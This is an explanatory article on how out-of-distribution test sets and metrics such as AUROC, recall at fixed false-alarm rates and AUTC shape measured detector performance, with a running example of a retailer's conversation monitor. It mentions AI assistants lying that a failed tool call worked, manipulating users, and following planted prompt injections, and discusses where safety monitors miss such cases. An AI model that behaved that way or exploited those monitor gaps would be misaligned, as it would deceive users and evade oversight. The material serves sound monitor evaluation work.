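# Designing out-of-distribution evaluations: how random noise, structured inputs and held-out tasks change the measured AUROC

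## Out-of-distribution inputs, detectors and test sets

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when an input to a machine-learning model comes from a different source than its training data. Such inputs are called out-of-distribution (OOD), while inputs from the same source as the training data are called in-distribution (ID). Detection is needed because most models rely on what *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls the closed-world assumption, which is that inputs in use follow the same distribution as the training examples. Deployed models often receive inputs that violate this assumption. The paper gives the example of a food classifier to which somebody uploads a selfie. The classifier can only choose among dishes, so without an extra check it will label the selfie as one of them.

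A network's output may not show that it has made a mistake. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network that reads handwritten digits, and the network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. A detector is meant to catch such inputs before anyone acts on the answer. When it flags one, a self-driving car can hand control back to the driver, and a medical system can pass the scan to a doctor.

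Monitors for language-model assistants have the same problem. Developers often run a guard model, trained on its own data, to label the assistant's conversations safe or unsafe. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) give the example of a guard model whose training conversations contain only successful function calls (requests from the assistant to an outside program), all labelled "safe". In use, a call fails and the assistant tells the user that it worked. The guard model labels the conversation safe because it has only seen harmless function calls. Feng and colleagues propose adding an OOD detector. The detector measures only how far a conversation is from the training data, so it flags unfamiliar conversations, which are often harmless.

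### A score, a threshold and an alarm

Suppose a retailer runs an AI assistant for its customers, with a monitor that sorts each conversation into "routine", "complaint" or "policy breach". The retailer's engineers built the monitor on past customer-service conversations, and they also want to know when a new conversation resembles none of those.

The detector they add computes a score S(x) for each conversation x and raises an alarm if S(x) ≥ λ, where λ is a threshold. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, uses the same rule, and a higher score means a less familiar input. Many papers score familiarity instead, so a reader has to flip the sign of their scores before comparing them with these.

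Feng and colleagues use only ID data to set the threshold, choosing it so that 1% of safe ID conversations score above it. This share is the false-alarm rate. A retailer with 10,000 ordinary conversations a day could therefore predict before launch that it would get about 100 false alarms a day, as long as the way its customers write doesn't change. Recall, the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags, can't be measured without OOD inputs, and it varies with the inputs chosen. AUROC summarises the trade-off between recall and the false-alarm rate over all thresholds, so it also depends on the choice of OOD inputs.

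### Three basic scores

The simplest score uses the classifier's own confidence. For each class k the last layer of the network produces a number z_k, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel take the largest of these, the maximum softmax probability, and treat a low value as a sign that the input may be unfamiliar. The score is 1 − max p_k, so a higher score indicates a less familiar input. *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (2019) uses this form for dialogue systems. If the retailer's monitor produces logits of 4, 1 and 0 for its three classes, the largest probability is 0.94 and the score is 0.06. With logits of 1.5, 1 and 0.5, the largest probability is 0.51 and the score is 0.49.

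Softmax probabilities must add up to one over the known classes, so the model can't assign any probability to "none of these". The exponential also magnifies small differences between logits. With three classes, a logit 5 higher than the other two already gets a probability of 99%. This is why a digit classifier can assign high confidence to noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel still found the score useful because familiar inputs tended to get even higher confidence, so the ranking is informative even when the probabilities themselves are wrong.

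Mahalanobis distance works on the network's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes its answer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, run the training data through the network and record a vector of activations f(x) for each example. They compute the mean vector μ_c of each class c, plus one covariance matrix Σ for all classes together, which describes how widely the activations spread in each direction and how they vary together. A new input's score is its distance from the nearest class mean:

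$$M(x) = \min_c \,(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)$$

(Their score is the negative of this. Strictly, the distance is the square root, which ranks inputs identically.) The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ scales each displacement relative to the normal spread. If two uncorrelated activations have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a displacement of 5 adds 25 to the score along the first and 0.25 along the second.

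Lee and colleagues argue that activations are more useful than the softmax output for detecting unfamiliar inputs, since a classifier can be very confident about a point far from both its decision boundary and its training data. Feng and colleagues use a version without classes, fitting a single Gaussian (a multidimensional bell curve) to the activations of safe conversations. But the method can only measure differences that the activations preserve. A network may discard distinctions that did not matter in its training set, as Feng and colleagues suspect happened with some of their test conversations, and the activations of an unfamiliar input then resemble those of familiar ones.

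Perplexity needs a language model, which predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. For a text of T tokens,

$$\mathrm{PP}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

or, as *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) puts it in words, the exponentiated average negative log-likelihood. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. To build a detector, Feng and colleagues train a language model further on safe conversations from the training set and take high perplexity on a new conversation as the sign of novelty.

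Perplexity averages over all tokens, so a few surprising ones have little effect on it. If a model gives every token in a 200-token conversation a probability of 1/5, the perplexity is 5. If five of those tokens instead have a probability of 1/1000, it rises only to about 5.7. Feng and colleagues saw this with lies about function calls, where only a few tokens are anomalous. Unfamiliar text can also be easy to predict. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) reports that a summarisation model trained on one news collection produced outputs with lower perplexity on articles from another.

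### Change of appearance and change of kind

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs differs from the training data but the categories stay the same. Under semantic shift, new categories appear. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes and gives the example of a vision system that encounters a bicycle for the first time (semantic) or has to work at night (covariate). For text, *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) contrasts film and book reviews, which use similar words of praise for different subjects, with a flight-booking system that receives a request for meal vouchers. As Yang and colleagues point out, a change in the categories also changes the inputs, so test sets for semantic shift usually contain covariate shift as well.

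The distinction matters because different scores respond to different shifts. A classifier's confidence depends on the features that separate its classes. Features that are independent of the class cancel out of the calculation, at least for an ideal classifier, so changing them doesn't affect the confidence. Perplexity depends on every feature of the text. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts* tested this with two fairly small language models, RoBERTa for softmax confidence and GPT-2 for perplexity. With film reviews as ID and reviews of businesses as OOD, perplexity reached an AUROC of 0.99 and softmax confidence 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. With five news categories as ID and the remaining categories as OOD, perplexity reached 0.60 and confidence 0.79. Perplexity did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons dominated by a change of background, and confidence did better in both comparisons with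 new categories. In these tests, the better detector depended on the type of shift, though two comparisons are few to judge new categories by.

It is also not obvious that a detector should flag covariate shift at all. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry photograph of a dog as ID, because a good classifier should label it "dog". Yang and colleagues agree for most classification tasks, but allow exceptions for medical images and for game-playing agents, where the designers may want the model to reject any input that differs from its training environment.

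### Near-OOD and far-OOD

Researchers also divide OOD inputs into near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the training data, and far-OOD inputs, which hardly resemble it at all. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane and bird, the usual near-OOD set is CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other objects. Images of house numbers and textures are far-OOD. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç et al., 2026) describes near-OOD samples as "semantically or visually closer" to the ID classes.

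Papers disagree on what separates near-OOD from far-OOD data. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes visual similarity from similarity of meaning. Near-OOD images look like the training data but mean something else, far-OOD images differ in both respects, and images that look different but keep their meaning are "shifted". The first *OpenOOD* benchmark (2022) likewise reserves near-OOD for semantic shift without an obvious change of style. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) instead measures how readily an ensemble of classifiers confuses the OOD images with an ID class. The two approaches can give the same pair of datasets different labels. With handwritten digits as ID, *OpenOOD* labels the clothing images of FashionMNIST near-OOD because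 the background style is similar, but they are far-OOD by the confusion measure.

Zhang and colleagues divide OOD datasets into near-OOD and far-OOD by content for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, they divide them by how well existing detectors do on them, because its thousand categories make closeness of meaning hard to judge. This is a sensible way to rank difficulty, but it makes "detectors do better on far-OOD" true partly by construction, so anyone quoting a near-OOD or far-OOD result should name the datasets.

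### Neighbouring tasks

Several research fields study unfamiliar inputs, and their names overlap. Anomaly detection defines what is normal, such as an undamaged part on an assembly line, and looks for deviations from it without needing to tell normal items apart. The surveys disagree on its exact scope. Yang and colleagues include both kinds of shift, whereas *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) pairs it with covariate shift. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes it by the fact that the training data may already contain some unlabelled anomalies.

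Open-set recognition requires a classifier to label known classes correctly and reject unknown ones. For classifiers, this is nearly the same problem as OOD detection, and Yang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how researchers test. Open-set researchers split one dataset, training on some classes and testing on the rest. OOD researchers usually treat a whole dataset as ID and use other datasets as OOD, which allows many more incidental differences between the ID and OOD inputs.

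Unlike OOD detection, OOD generalisation concerns whether a model still performs well on shifted inputs. A road-sign classifier that reads signs correctly in snow generalises well, whether or not a detector flags the snow. The two goals can conflict on the same image, since an alarm is undesirable when the model would have handled the input correctly. Yang and colleagues reconcile them by defining the target of detection as inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize", which leaves the designers to decide which inputs those are.

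### Out of which distribution?

Whether an input is OOD depends on the data it is compared with. A photograph of a car is OOD for an animal classifier but ID for a vehicle classifier. Zhang and colleagues formally define a distribution as OOD with respect to a reference distribution if nearly all of its probability falls in regions where the reference distribution has practically none. Under a strict reading, two bell curves would never be OOD with respect to each other, however far apart their centres, because they always overlap a little. In practice, researchers use the term more loosely to mean data from a different source, so they should state which data it differs from and in what respect.

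For language models, the first detail is easy to get wrong because a monitor is trained in several stages on different data. The underlying model may have been trained on millions of function calls during pretraining, the first and broadest stage. Existing guard models have also been trained on vast safety datasets, which makes it hard to find failures that are OOD for them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on a restricted set that leaves out chosen kinds of failure. Their test conversations are OOD with respect to that set, but often not with respect to the pretraining data. They defend this choice by arguing that a guard model learns which behaviour is acceptable mostly from the later training.

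Once the reference distribution is fixed, everything else is potentially OOD, so the set of possible OOD inputs is unbounded. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that any OOD test set is a proxy. Sampling evenly from everything else does not solve this problem, because the sample would be almost all noise. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10^470 different messages of 100 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish.

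The retailer's engineers face that choice. Three test sets they might try are all OOD with respect to the past customer-service conversations, in quite different respects:

| Test set | How the engineers make it | What is unfamiliar | What stays familiar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random tokens | Draw each token independently from the vocabulary | Almost everything, including word order | The vocabulary |
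| Repeated text | Paste "Where is my parcel?" fifty times | The repetition | Every word and every sentence |
| New tool-using tasks | Collect conversations in which the assistant looks up orders and issues refunds through outside programs | The tool calls, their results and what the assistant says about them | Customers, products, tone |

The third set counts as a held-out task family only if no conversation of that type was used to build or tune the monitor. It might include a refund tool call that fails while the assistant tells the customer the money is on its way, similar to the case from Feng and colleagues. Random tokens are far-OOD by any of the definitions above, and the tool-using tasks are near-OOD. Repeated text is harder to classify because it looks like nothing a customer would normally send, yet the monitor has processed each of its sentences many times.

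## What AUROC measures and what it leaves out

The retailer's engineers want to measure how well their detector does on each of their three test sets. The usual metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest, so the engineers can draw it before choosing a threshold.

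### Building the curve

Suppose four ID conversations have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 5, and three OOD conversations have scores of 3, 4 and 6. With the threshold above 6, the detector raises no alarms. The engineers then lower it one score at a time and count what it flags:

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| above 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
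| 3 | 2/4 | 1 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve joins the points, with recall on the vertical axis and the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis. Each OOD conversation moves the curve up by 1/3, and each ID conversation moves it right by 1/4. At a threshold of 3, the detector picks up one of each, so the curve moves diagonally. A perfect detector's curve reaches a recall of 1 before it moves right, so the area under it is 1. Random scores produce a curve close to the diagonal, with an area of about 0.5.

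*Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values*, an introduction for clinicians, calculates the area under the ROC curve by dividing it into trapezoids. In its example, the pieces have areas of 0.083, 0.208 and 0.5, which add up to 0.79.

Counting pairs gives the same number. There are 4 × 3 = 12 ways to pair an ID conversation with an OOD conversation. The OOD conversation scores higher in 9 of them, the ID conversation scores higher in 2, and they tie in 1. Counting the tie as half gives 9.5 out of 12, or 0.79. The two methods agree because the area under the curve is the sum of one vertical strip per ID conversation, each with a width of 1/4 and a height equal to the share of OOD conversations that score above that ID conversation.

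The argument carries over to continuous scores. Let F(λ) be the false-alarm rate and R(λ) the recall at threshold λ, and let f_ID be the probability density of the ID scores. Then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \int_0^1 R \, dF = \int R(s)\, f_{\mathrm{ID}}(s)\, ds = P(S_{\mathrm{OOD}} > S_{\mathrm{ID}})$$

The middle expression uses the probability, for each possible ID score s, that an OOD input scores higher than s. According to the same clinical introduction, Hanley and McNeil showed in 1982 that the area is equivalent to the statistic of Wilcoxon's rank test, a standard way of comparing two groups.

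When scores are coarse, the AUROC formula needs a term for ties. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, adds ½P(S_OOD = S_ID), as in the example above. The formula in *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) counts only strict inequalities. A detector that gives every input the same score gets 0.5 from Gao's formula and 0 from the other, so anyone comparing detectors with coarse scores should check which formula was used.

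### One detector, several AUROCs

The probability depends on the scoring function, the ID distribution and the OOD distribution. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) includes all three when it writes the area as AUC_f(p(x|i), p(x|o)), where f is the scoring function and i and o stand for "in" and "out". The common shorthand "the detector's AUROC" leaves out both distributions.

Some invented numbers show how much that matters. Suppose the retailer's detector gives ordinary customer conversations scores that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and gives some OOD set scores that follow N(m,1). Draw one score from each. The OOD score minus the ID score has mean m and variance 2, so

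$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(S_{\mathrm{OOD}} - S_{\mathrm{ID}} > 0) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Random tokens might have m = 8, because almost everything about them is unusual, and the AUROC is then almost exactly 1. Held-out tool-using tasks might have m = 1, which gives an AUROC of 0.76. Repeated text can be so easy to predict that it scores lower than a normal conversation, and if m = −2, the AUROC is 0.08.

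These are three different quantities. More random-token messages would reduce the sampling error in the first, but the engineers would learn nothing about refunds from them.

Real detectors vary in the same way. *Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 detectors on one image classifier trained on ImageNet, using eight OOD sets. A nearest-neighbour detector, which scores an image by its distance from the most similar training images, reached an AUROC of 0.98 on photographs of textures but 0.64 on new categories chosen for their closeness to ImageNet's own. The ranking of the detectors changed too. A variant of Mahalanobis distance came first on the close categories, at 0.78, and last on textures, at 0.83, so somebody choosing a detector from the texture results alone would have rejected the best one for the close categories.

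### Pooled test sets

Testers often mix several kinds of OOD input into one set. The AUROC of the mixture is the weighted mean of the AUROCs of its parts. To prove this, let a share w_k of the pooled set come from part k, with the weights adding up to 1. A random OOD input comes from part k with probability w_k, so by the law of total probability

$$P(S_{\mathrm{OOD}} > S_{\mathrm{ID}}) = \sum_k w_k \, P(S_{\mathrm{OOD}} > S_{\mathrm{ID}} \mid \text{part } k) = \sum_k w_k \,\mathrm{AUROC}_k$$

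Ties, which count as half, split up in the same way. The only assumption is that every part uses the same ID inputs, so the proof holds for any detector and any shape of distribution.

If 80% of the retailer's OOD set is random tokens and 20% is held-out tasks, the AUROC is 0.8 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 0.76 = 0.95. The engineers could raise it to 0.99 by increasing the share of noise to 96%, without changing the detector. Equal shares of noise, held-out tasks and repeated text would give 0.61, which looks mediocre but doesn't reflect how the detector performs on any of the three.

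Averaging over datasets is the same operation with equal weights. The nearest-neighbour detector averages 0.83 over the eight sets of Dadalto and colleagues, and a reader couldn't infer the 0.64 from that figure. Average recall at a fixed threshold can also hide differences between datasets. Feng and colleagues' best monitor for one of their models combined a guard model with two OOD detectors and caught an average of 45.7% of unsafe conversations over seven test sets. It caught 89.7% of the conversations in which the assistant tries to control the user, but 0.6% of those in which the assistant writes insecure code.

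ID inputs can be a mixture too. In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) split the ID images into those the classifier labelled correctly and those it got wrong, and calculated an AUROC for each group against the same OOD images. For softmax confidence, the median AUROC for the misclassified images was about 0.5 across 396 classifiers. Confidence was low on both the misclassified ID images and the OOD images, so it could not separate them.

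By the same identity, suppose confidence separates OOD inputs from correctly classified images with an AUROC of 0.95, and from misclassified images with an AUROC of 0.50. The overall AUROC is then 0.93 for a classifier with 95% accuracy and 0.77 for one with 60% accuracy. Only the classifier's accuracy has changed, since the OOD set and the two separate AUROCs are the same in both cases. Whether the drop should count against the detector depends on its purpose, since an operator may want an alarm on an input that the classifier gets wrong.

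### Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate

AUROC covers all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%, but the retailer can tolerate only a small one. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold for N(0,1) scores is 2.33. Nearly all random-token messages score above it. Conversations from the held-out tasks have N(1,1) scores, so the detector flags only 9% of them at this threshold, even though its AUROC of 0.76 is well above chance.

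Pooling the inputs hides this as well. On the set with 80% noise, recall is 82% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but nearly all of the detected inputs are noise. The engineers have to report recall separately for each kind of input.

Two OOD sets with the same AUROC can also differ in recall. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors* points out that one value of the area can belong to several curves with different behaviour. In the Gaussian example, it is enough to change the spread of the OOD scores and move their mean so that the AUROC stays at 0.76:

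| Standard deviation of OOD scores | Mean of OOD scores | AUROC | Recall at 1% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.76 | practically 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 3 | 2.24 | 0.76 | 49% |

When the OOD scores are widely spread, many are far above the score of any ordinary conversation, while others are far below. Nearly all of them are a little above average when the spread is narrow, and thousands of ordinary conversations score in that same range.

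A very high AUROC does put a limit on the miss rate. Let A be the AUROC, α the false-alarm rate and r the recall at α. The ROC curve never falls, so it is at most r to the left of α and at most 1 to the right. Hence A ≤ αr + (1 − α), which rearranges to

$$1 - r \;\le\; \frac{1-A}{\alpha}$$

If a detector may flag at most 1% of ID inputs (α = 1%), an AUROC of 0.999 guarantees that it misses at most 10% of OOD inputs. An AUROC of 0.99, which is higher than most that papers present as strong results, guarantees no limit on the miss rate. The 1% of ID inputs that the detector may flag could all score higher than every OOD input, and it would then miss every OOD input.

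Gao measured the gap in practice for monitors that read a language model's activations. These monitors detect properties such as high-stakes requests or coming refusals rather than novelty, but the same statistics apply. The best monitor for high-stakes requests had an AUROC of 0.957, but its recall was 64% at a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 5%. Recall was this low partly because Gao chose a cautious threshold, one that would meet that limit with 95% confidence. The actual false-alarm rate on the test data was only 0.7%, so a looser threshold would have caught more of these requests.

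A more extreme result comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results contain planted instructions and the monitor must predict whether the AI agent will follow them. One monitor reached an AUROC of 0.92 over individual attempts but caught none of 38 cases at the 5% threshold. The 5% false-alarm rate was measured over cases, each consisting of ten attempts at the same task. An alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for the whole case, so the threshold had to be much stricter. If attempts are independent, a 5% false-alarm rate for each one becomes 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40% for a set of ten.

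The retailer would have the same problem if its detector scored single messages. With ten messages in a conversation and a 1% false-alarm rate for each, about 9.6% of ordinary conversations would set off at least one alarm, again assuming independence. The engineers had planned for 100 false alarms a day and would get more than 900. An AUROC calculated from single messages does not measure how often false alarms occur per conversation.

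AUROC and recall can move in opposite directions. In an exploratory test, Gao retrained a monitor that predicts refusals, optimizing it only for false-alarm rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, while its recall at the 10% threshold rose from 78% to 81% and its false alarms decreased. This is weak evidence for the training method, because Gao had already seen the test results and a version aimed at 5% lost recall. But it does show that the monitor with the higher AUROC can be the wrong choice for a given limit on false alarms.

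### Thresholds that do not transfer

Each AUROC sweeps through all the thresholds afresh. Two sets can therefore both have a high AUROC although no single threshold works for both.

Some metrics make this worse by taking the threshold from the OOD set. A common one is FPR95, the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the OOD inputs. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for game-playing and control agents, uses it because a deployed detector works at one threshold. The threshold, however, depends on the anomalies the tester happened to choose. For the retailer's test sets it would be:

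| OOD set | AUROC | Recall at 1% false alarms | Threshold for 95% recall | False-alarm rate at that threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random tokens | 1.00 | practically 100% | 6.36 | practically 0 |
| Held-out tasks | 0.76 | 9% | −0.64 | 74% |
| Repeated text | 0.08 | under 0.001% | −3.64 | 99.99% |
| 80% noise, 20% tasks | 0.95 | 82% | 0.33 | 37% |

An engineer who tuned the threshold on random tokens would set it at 6.36 and get nearly perfect results on them, but at that threshold the detector would flag fewer than one in ten million of the held-out task conversations.

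FPR95 can mean two different things, because papers disagree about which class is "positive". *OOD-RL-Bench* treats anomalies as positive. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of arc welding, describes the reverse convention, in which the threshold accepts 95% of the ID inputs and the metric is the share of OOD inputs that pass as ID. This is the miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate. Both versions give 74% for the held-out tasks because the two bell curves have the same shape, but they usually differ with real scores.

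The simplest remedy is to set the threshold on ID data, as Feng and colleagues do. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection From Semantic Similarity Scores* (2020) recommends this for practical use, and *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) reports recall at a fixed 5% false-alarm rate alongside AUROC.

A threshold set to limit false alarms can still fail if the ID inputs change. On AgentDojo, thresholds that Gao set for at most 10% false alarms produced 19% to 20% on the test cases. For one of the monitors, Gao calculated that a result this bad would have about a 0.2% chance of occurring if the test cases came from the same distribution as the cases used to set the threshold. Retraining can also shift the scores. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* reports significant changes between training runs of the same method and suggests a majority vote over five independently trained detectors.

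### The area under the threshold curve

Humblot-Renaux and other researchers have proposed the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), a metric that penalises detectors whose ID and OOD scores lie close together. They object to treating OOD detection as a ranking problem and leaving the choice of threshold for later. Two detectors can both have an AUROC of 1 because they rank every OOD input above every ID input, even if one leaves a wide gap between the two groups' scores and the other a narrow one. A slightly misplaced threshold causes misses or false alarms when the gap is narrow, but not when it is wide.

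AUTC puts the threshold on the horizontal axis. Assume that all scores lie between 0 and 1. One curve shows the false-alarm rate at each threshold and another the miss rate, and AUTC is the average of the areas under the two:

$$\mathrm{AUTC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\int_0^1 F(\lambda)\,d\lambda + \int_0^1 \big(1-R(\lambda)\big)\,d\lambda\right)$$

Lower is better. The integrals are easy to work out. An ID input with a score of 0.3 causes a false alarm at every threshold from 0 to 0.3, so it contributes 0.3 to the first area. An OOD input with a score of 0.7 is a miss at every threshold from 0.7 to 1, so it also contributes 0.3. Averaged over all inputs, the first area is the mean ID score and the second is 1 minus the mean OOD score:

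$$\mathrm{AUTC} = \frac{1}{2}\Big(1 - \big(\bar S_{\mathrm{OOD}} - \bar S_{\mathrm{ID}}\big)\Big)$$

A detector with ID scores of 0 and 0.1 and OOD scores of 0.9 and 1 has an AUROC of 1, and so does a detector with ID scores of 0 and 0.49 and OOD scores of 0.51 and 1. Their AUTCs are 0.05 and 0.245, so AUTC distinguishes the wide gap from the narrow one, as its designers intended.

But AUTC depends only on the difference between two means, and most detectors' scores must first be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The software library pytorch-ood rescales ID and OOD scores together by subtracting the lowest score and dividing by the range, so a single extreme input can change the result. Suppose the scores for ordinary conversations and held-out tasks range from −4 to 5, with means of 0 and 1. The difference between the means is 1/9 of the range, and AUTC is 0.44. If one of ten thousand OOD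 conversations instead scores 50, the range grows to 54 and AUTC rises to 0.49, close to the 0.5 of a useless detector, while AUROC hardly changes.

AUTC also depends on the scale of the score. Suppose two ID texts have log perplexities of 1 and 2, and three OOD texts have 3, 4 and 6. AUTC is 0.22. If the score is perplexity itself, the exponential of these numbers, AUTC is 0.31. The ranking is the same in both cases, and every threshold on one scale has a counterpart on the other that flags the same texts. Differences in AUTC between detectors therefore partly reflect the scales their designers chose for the scores.

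AUTC also weights all parts of the threshold scale equally, including those that produce far more false alarms than the retailer could accept, and its value still depends on the OOD set. The arc-welding study adopts AUTC because it reflects how well the scores are separated and doesn't require choosing a threshold. However, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues used AUROC in their study of mislabelled training data, describing it as the most commonly reported metric.

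### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but what it means for the people who read the alarms depends on how often OOD inputs occur. Let π be the share of OOD inputs in use. The share of alarms that are true, which statisticians call precision, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi) F}$$

Suppose one conversation in a thousand is OOD, recall is 45% and the false-alarm rate is 1%. Of the retailer's 10,000 conversations a day, 10 are OOD, and the detector catches 4.5 of them on average. The other 9,990 produce about 100 false alarms. Only about 4% of the alarms are correct, so the staff read about 23 flagged conversations for each one that is OOD.

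Improving recall alone would not help much, because the 100 false alarms would remain. Even with perfect recall, only 9% of alarms would be true. To make half the alarms true at 45% recall, the engineers would have to reduce the false-alarm rate to about 0.045%.

The assumed recall of 45% is close to Feng and colleagues' best average recall. If the rare conversations were all of one type, the share of alarms that are true would range from 0.06% for their hardest test set to 8% for their easiest.

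*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) makes the same point about software that looks for early signs of cancer in the esophagus. When few patients are ill, even a low false-alarm rate can produce a prohibitive number of false alarms, and AUROC does not show this.

Some researchers also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which *DCV-ROOD* describes as particularly informative when OOD inputs are rare. Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on the share of OOD inputs in the test set, which the tester chooses. The retailer's detector has a precision of 4% in use, but at the same threshold it would have a precision of 98% in a test with equal numbers of ID and OOD conversations. AUPR is therefore informative about deployment only if the test has a realistic share of OOD inputs or the tester reweights the results to match one.

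The calculation also counts an alarm on any OOD conversation as correct, even if the conversation is harmless. Feng and colleagues tested this with safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili. Their guard model combined with a Mahalanobis detector flagged 98.4% of them, at a threshold that flagged 1% of safe ID conversations. This would count as excellent detection under AUROC, but a retailer that had just opened a shop in Kenya would get an alarm for almost every Swahili-speaking customer. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's training data reduced the figure to 7.6%, so these false alarms are easy to reduce once someone notices them.

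### Why researchers keep using AUROC

AUROC remains useful for comparing detectors. Perplexity, Mahalanobis distance and softmax confidence have different units, so their raw scores can't be compared. AUROC depends only on how each detector ranks the inputs, so any transformation that preserves the ranking leaves it unchanged. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* gives this as one reason for choosing AUROC, and the lack of a threshold as another. A research team developing a detector for many possible users can't know whether those users will tolerate 1% or 10% false alarms.

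AUROC also doesn't depend on the ratio of ID to OOD inputs in the test, so two labs with differently sized test sets can compare results if they draw from the same two distributions. It is also less sensitive to single inputs than recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, because it uses every score. With 500 ID conversations, a threshold for 1% false alarms depends on the five highest scores, and one odd conversation among those five can noticeably change the measured recall, but it can change AUROC by at most 0.002.

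These advantages hold only when AUROC is computed separately for each OOD set. Separate AUROCs would have shown the retailer's engineers that the detector ranks repeated text below ordinary conversations. Recall at a strict threshold can't distinguish this problem from a detector that is merely weak. To tell the staff what to expect from the alarms, the engineers would still need the recall on held-out tasks, which was 9%, and an estimate of how often such tasks occur.

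## Random noise as a test input

Random tokens are the easiest of the retailer's three test sets to make, because a short program can generate any number of them with no collecting or labeling. Noise also can't contain familiar objects by accident, as test sets of photographs often do. Researchers have used it since the earliest papers on OOD detection, and it often produces some of the highest AUROCs they report.

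### The usual noise sets

A noise input consists of values drawn independently at random. For images, the usual reference is *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), which introduced the ODIN detector. The paper uses two sets of 10,000 noise images, one uniform and one Gaussian. In the uniform set, each pixel's red, green and blue values come from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. In the Gaussian set, they come from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and variance 1 and are then clipped to the range from 0 to 1.

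The range from 0 to 1 extends only half a standard deviation to either side of the mean, so about 31% of the draws fall below 0 and another 31% above 1. Clipping sets these to exactly 0 or 1, so most pixel values in the images are fully saturated.

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, also use Gaussian noise with mean 0.5, but they pick a standard deviation between 0.05 and 0.5 for each image. At 0.05, the image is almost plain grey with a faint grain. "Gaussian noise" in two papers can therefore mean two very different tests. Bitterwolf and his co-authors include two further kinds. In Rademacher noise, each colour value is either 0 or 1 with equal probability. Pixel permutation takes a real photograph and shuffles its pixels, which preserves the colours and destroys their arrangement. (Shuffled pixels are not strictly independent, because the program can use each one only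 once, but in a large image this hardly matters.)

For text, the tester draws each token uniformly from the vocabulary, so rare tokens appear as often as common ones. For instrument readings, the tester either replaces every reading with an independent random number or adds an independent random error to it. Adding noise is usually the milder test because the input still contains information about the true reading.

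### Results from 2016 and 2017

Salehi and colleagues credit Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with building test sets for it from existing datasets. These early test sets also included noise. With handwritten digits as the in-distribution (ID) data, softmax confidence reached an AUROC of 0.99 on uniform noise and 0.90 on Gaussian noise. With CIFAR-10 as ID, it reached 0.97 on Gaussian noise and 0.95 on photographs of scenes. With CIFAR-100, however, Gaussian noise was harder to detect than scenes, with an AUROC of 0.88 compared with 0.91.

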